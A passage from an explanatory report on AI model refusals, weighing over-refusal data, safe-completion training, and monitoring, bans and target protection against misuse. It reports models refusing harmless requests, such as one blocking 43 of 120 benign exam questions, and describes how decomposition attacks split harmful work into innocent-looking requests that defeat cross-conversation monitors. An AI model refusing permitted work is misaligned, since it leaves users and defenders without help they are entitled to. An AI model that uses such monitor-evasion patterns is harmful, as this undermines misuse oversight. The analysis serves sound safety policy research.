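Explaining the purpose of a request made the models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. Yet many of the criminals in Talos's 2026 logs got help by falsely claiming permission. Anyone can make such a claim, so it is poor evidence of purpose, whether a model treats it as reassuring or suspicious.

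*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested existing models with added defences. With one defence, Google's Gemma refused more than half of a set of safe but ambiguous requests. The same defence could behave very differently on another model, so a developer can't use the type of defence alone to predict how many safe requests a model will refuse.

In a small test published in June under the name seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was designed to include subjects close to the ones Anthropic was guarding, and it predates Anthropic's August repair of the biology classifier.

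As The Hacker News notes, Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions interrupted by its classifiers includes correctly blocked requests, so it is an upper limit on disruption from false positives across all sessions. It also averages over all users, including the many who never ask about security or biology. If only 4 percent of sessions touched those subjects and the classifiers interrupted every one, the average would still be below 5 percent.

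Refusals can reduce security overall if they hinder defenders more than attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software with ten flaws, two units of attacking effort and five of defending effort leave attackers with one usable flaw on average. If refusals halve both sides' efforts, that number falls to 0.75. But if attackers switch models and lose only a tenth of their effort, while defenders still lose half, it rises to 1.35. When defenders lose half their effort in this example, refusals improve security only if attackers lose more than a third of theirs.

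Defenders, like attackers, can switch models when one refuses their requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to use several models and run open-weight ones themselves. Switching limits the harm that refusals do to defenders, but the developers of the models they leave lose customers, and attackers make up a larger share of the remaining traffic.

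### Giving a partial answer

Users lose less help to refusals when a developer trains a model to give the safe part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a question about igniting fireworks material but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. In the new training, OpenAI judges the content of the answer instead of classifying users as good or bad.

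During training, graders give each answer a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A general explanation might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, while a polite refusal with suggestions might get a reward of 0.3. The model therefore learns to help as far as the rules allow.

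Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. On 620 biology requests, the new method was about as safe as refusal training and more helpful.

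Mistakes also tended to be less serious. Among unsafe biology answers, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's, though the two models differed in many other ways. The main tests used ordinary ChatGPT requests, so they don't show how well the method withstands determined attackers.

Partial answers probably work better for questions about biology than for requests to find software flaws. A student doesn't need a laboratory procedure to learn how viruses spread, but a programmer has to know exactly where a flaw is to repair it, and an attacker needs the same information to exploit it.

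### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Harmful work can often be divided into requests that each look harmless. A defence that evaluates each request separately can then stop the work only by refusing requests that it should allow. Evaluating individual requests more accurately doesn't solve this. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has the same weakness.

Monitoring across conversations can help if the developer can tell which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies in the case where the developer can't, using 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same capabilities. The policies were allowed to deny at most 1 percent of those innocent requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On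 kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

These results depend partly on the limits. A developer willing to block far more than 1 percent of requests in a subject, as Anthropic did for biology, might do better. The limits are more realistic for a subject with many legitimate users, such as computer security.

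The monitor also has to act in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a "harm window" for AI agents, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A weekly review might fall within the window for a biological project that takes months, but it would be too slow for an agent that breaks into a computer in ten minutes.

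### What can support or replace refusal

Some measures make harmful help more expensive to get, while others reduce the damage after an attacker gets it.

| Measure | Effect on the attacker's cost of getting help | Effect on the harm after a jailbreak succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring across conversations | Raises it if the developer can link the attacker's requests | Reduces it if the developer interrupts an unfinished project |
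| Identity checks | Raise it, because the attacker needs a false or stolen identity | Little direct effect, though they help investigators |
| Account bans | Raise it by the price of a new account | Reduce it only if the attacker still needs more help |
| Protecting the targets | No effect | Reduces it, whichever model the attacker used |

Identity checks make monitoring more effective by helping a developer link requests to one person. They can also reduce false positives without loosening the rules for attackers, because verified defenders can get answers that the model refuses to give others. But Sophos (2026) found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, which let a buyer use a model without opening an account. If a developer checks identity only at sign-up, the person it checked may not be the person using the model.

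Bans are easier to get around. Anthropic says people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. According to Cisco Talos, state-backed groups that lost access to leading hosted models switched to models they ran themselves. A ban may still be useful if the replacement is worse, but the developer can no longer see what the group is doing.

Protecting the targets is the only one of these measures that also works against someone using an open-weight model. Attackers cannot exploit a software flaw that has been repaired, and good backups limit the damage from a break-in. Vaccines and protective equipment play a similar role in biology, but they take much longer to prepare than most software repairs.

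Mozilla spent much of 2026 using successive Claude models to find and repair flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Pogorelec, said each round had left fewer and subtler flaws. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding them. Earlier repairs had evidently left many flaws that a better model could find, so defenders need early access to each new model to find those flaws before attackers do.

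Strict refusals can therefore leave targets less protected. Anthropic partly avoids this by offering Mythos 5.2 to business customers through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Customers can use it without joining the programme that vets security professionals. The product limits what they can do with the model, so Anthropic has less need to guess why they are asking.

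### When refusal is worth its cost

Refusal is most valuable when an answer would help an attacker far more than anything else available and few honest users need it. Detailed help with biological weapons meets both conditions. Biological weapons projects also tend to require many answers, so monitoring has more time to detect the attacker, and even imperfect refusals are an inconvenience.

Writing exploits is a harder case because professional testers need the same help. Refusing the general public can still be worthwhile if testers can get vetted access quickly and open-weight models remain clearly worse at the task. In July 2026, the best US models were still far ahead of Kimi K3 at attacking Chrome, so strong safeguards on those models denied attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

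The case for models refusing to look for flaws in source code is much weaker. Defenders use the answers to fix the flaws, attackers can often use another model, and a partial answer helps neither.

These judgements can change within months, in either direction. A new model may find flaws that no other model can, which would justify strict refusals while the owners of important software fix them. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, the same refusals may stop few attackers while still hindering defenders, and the developer should relax them.
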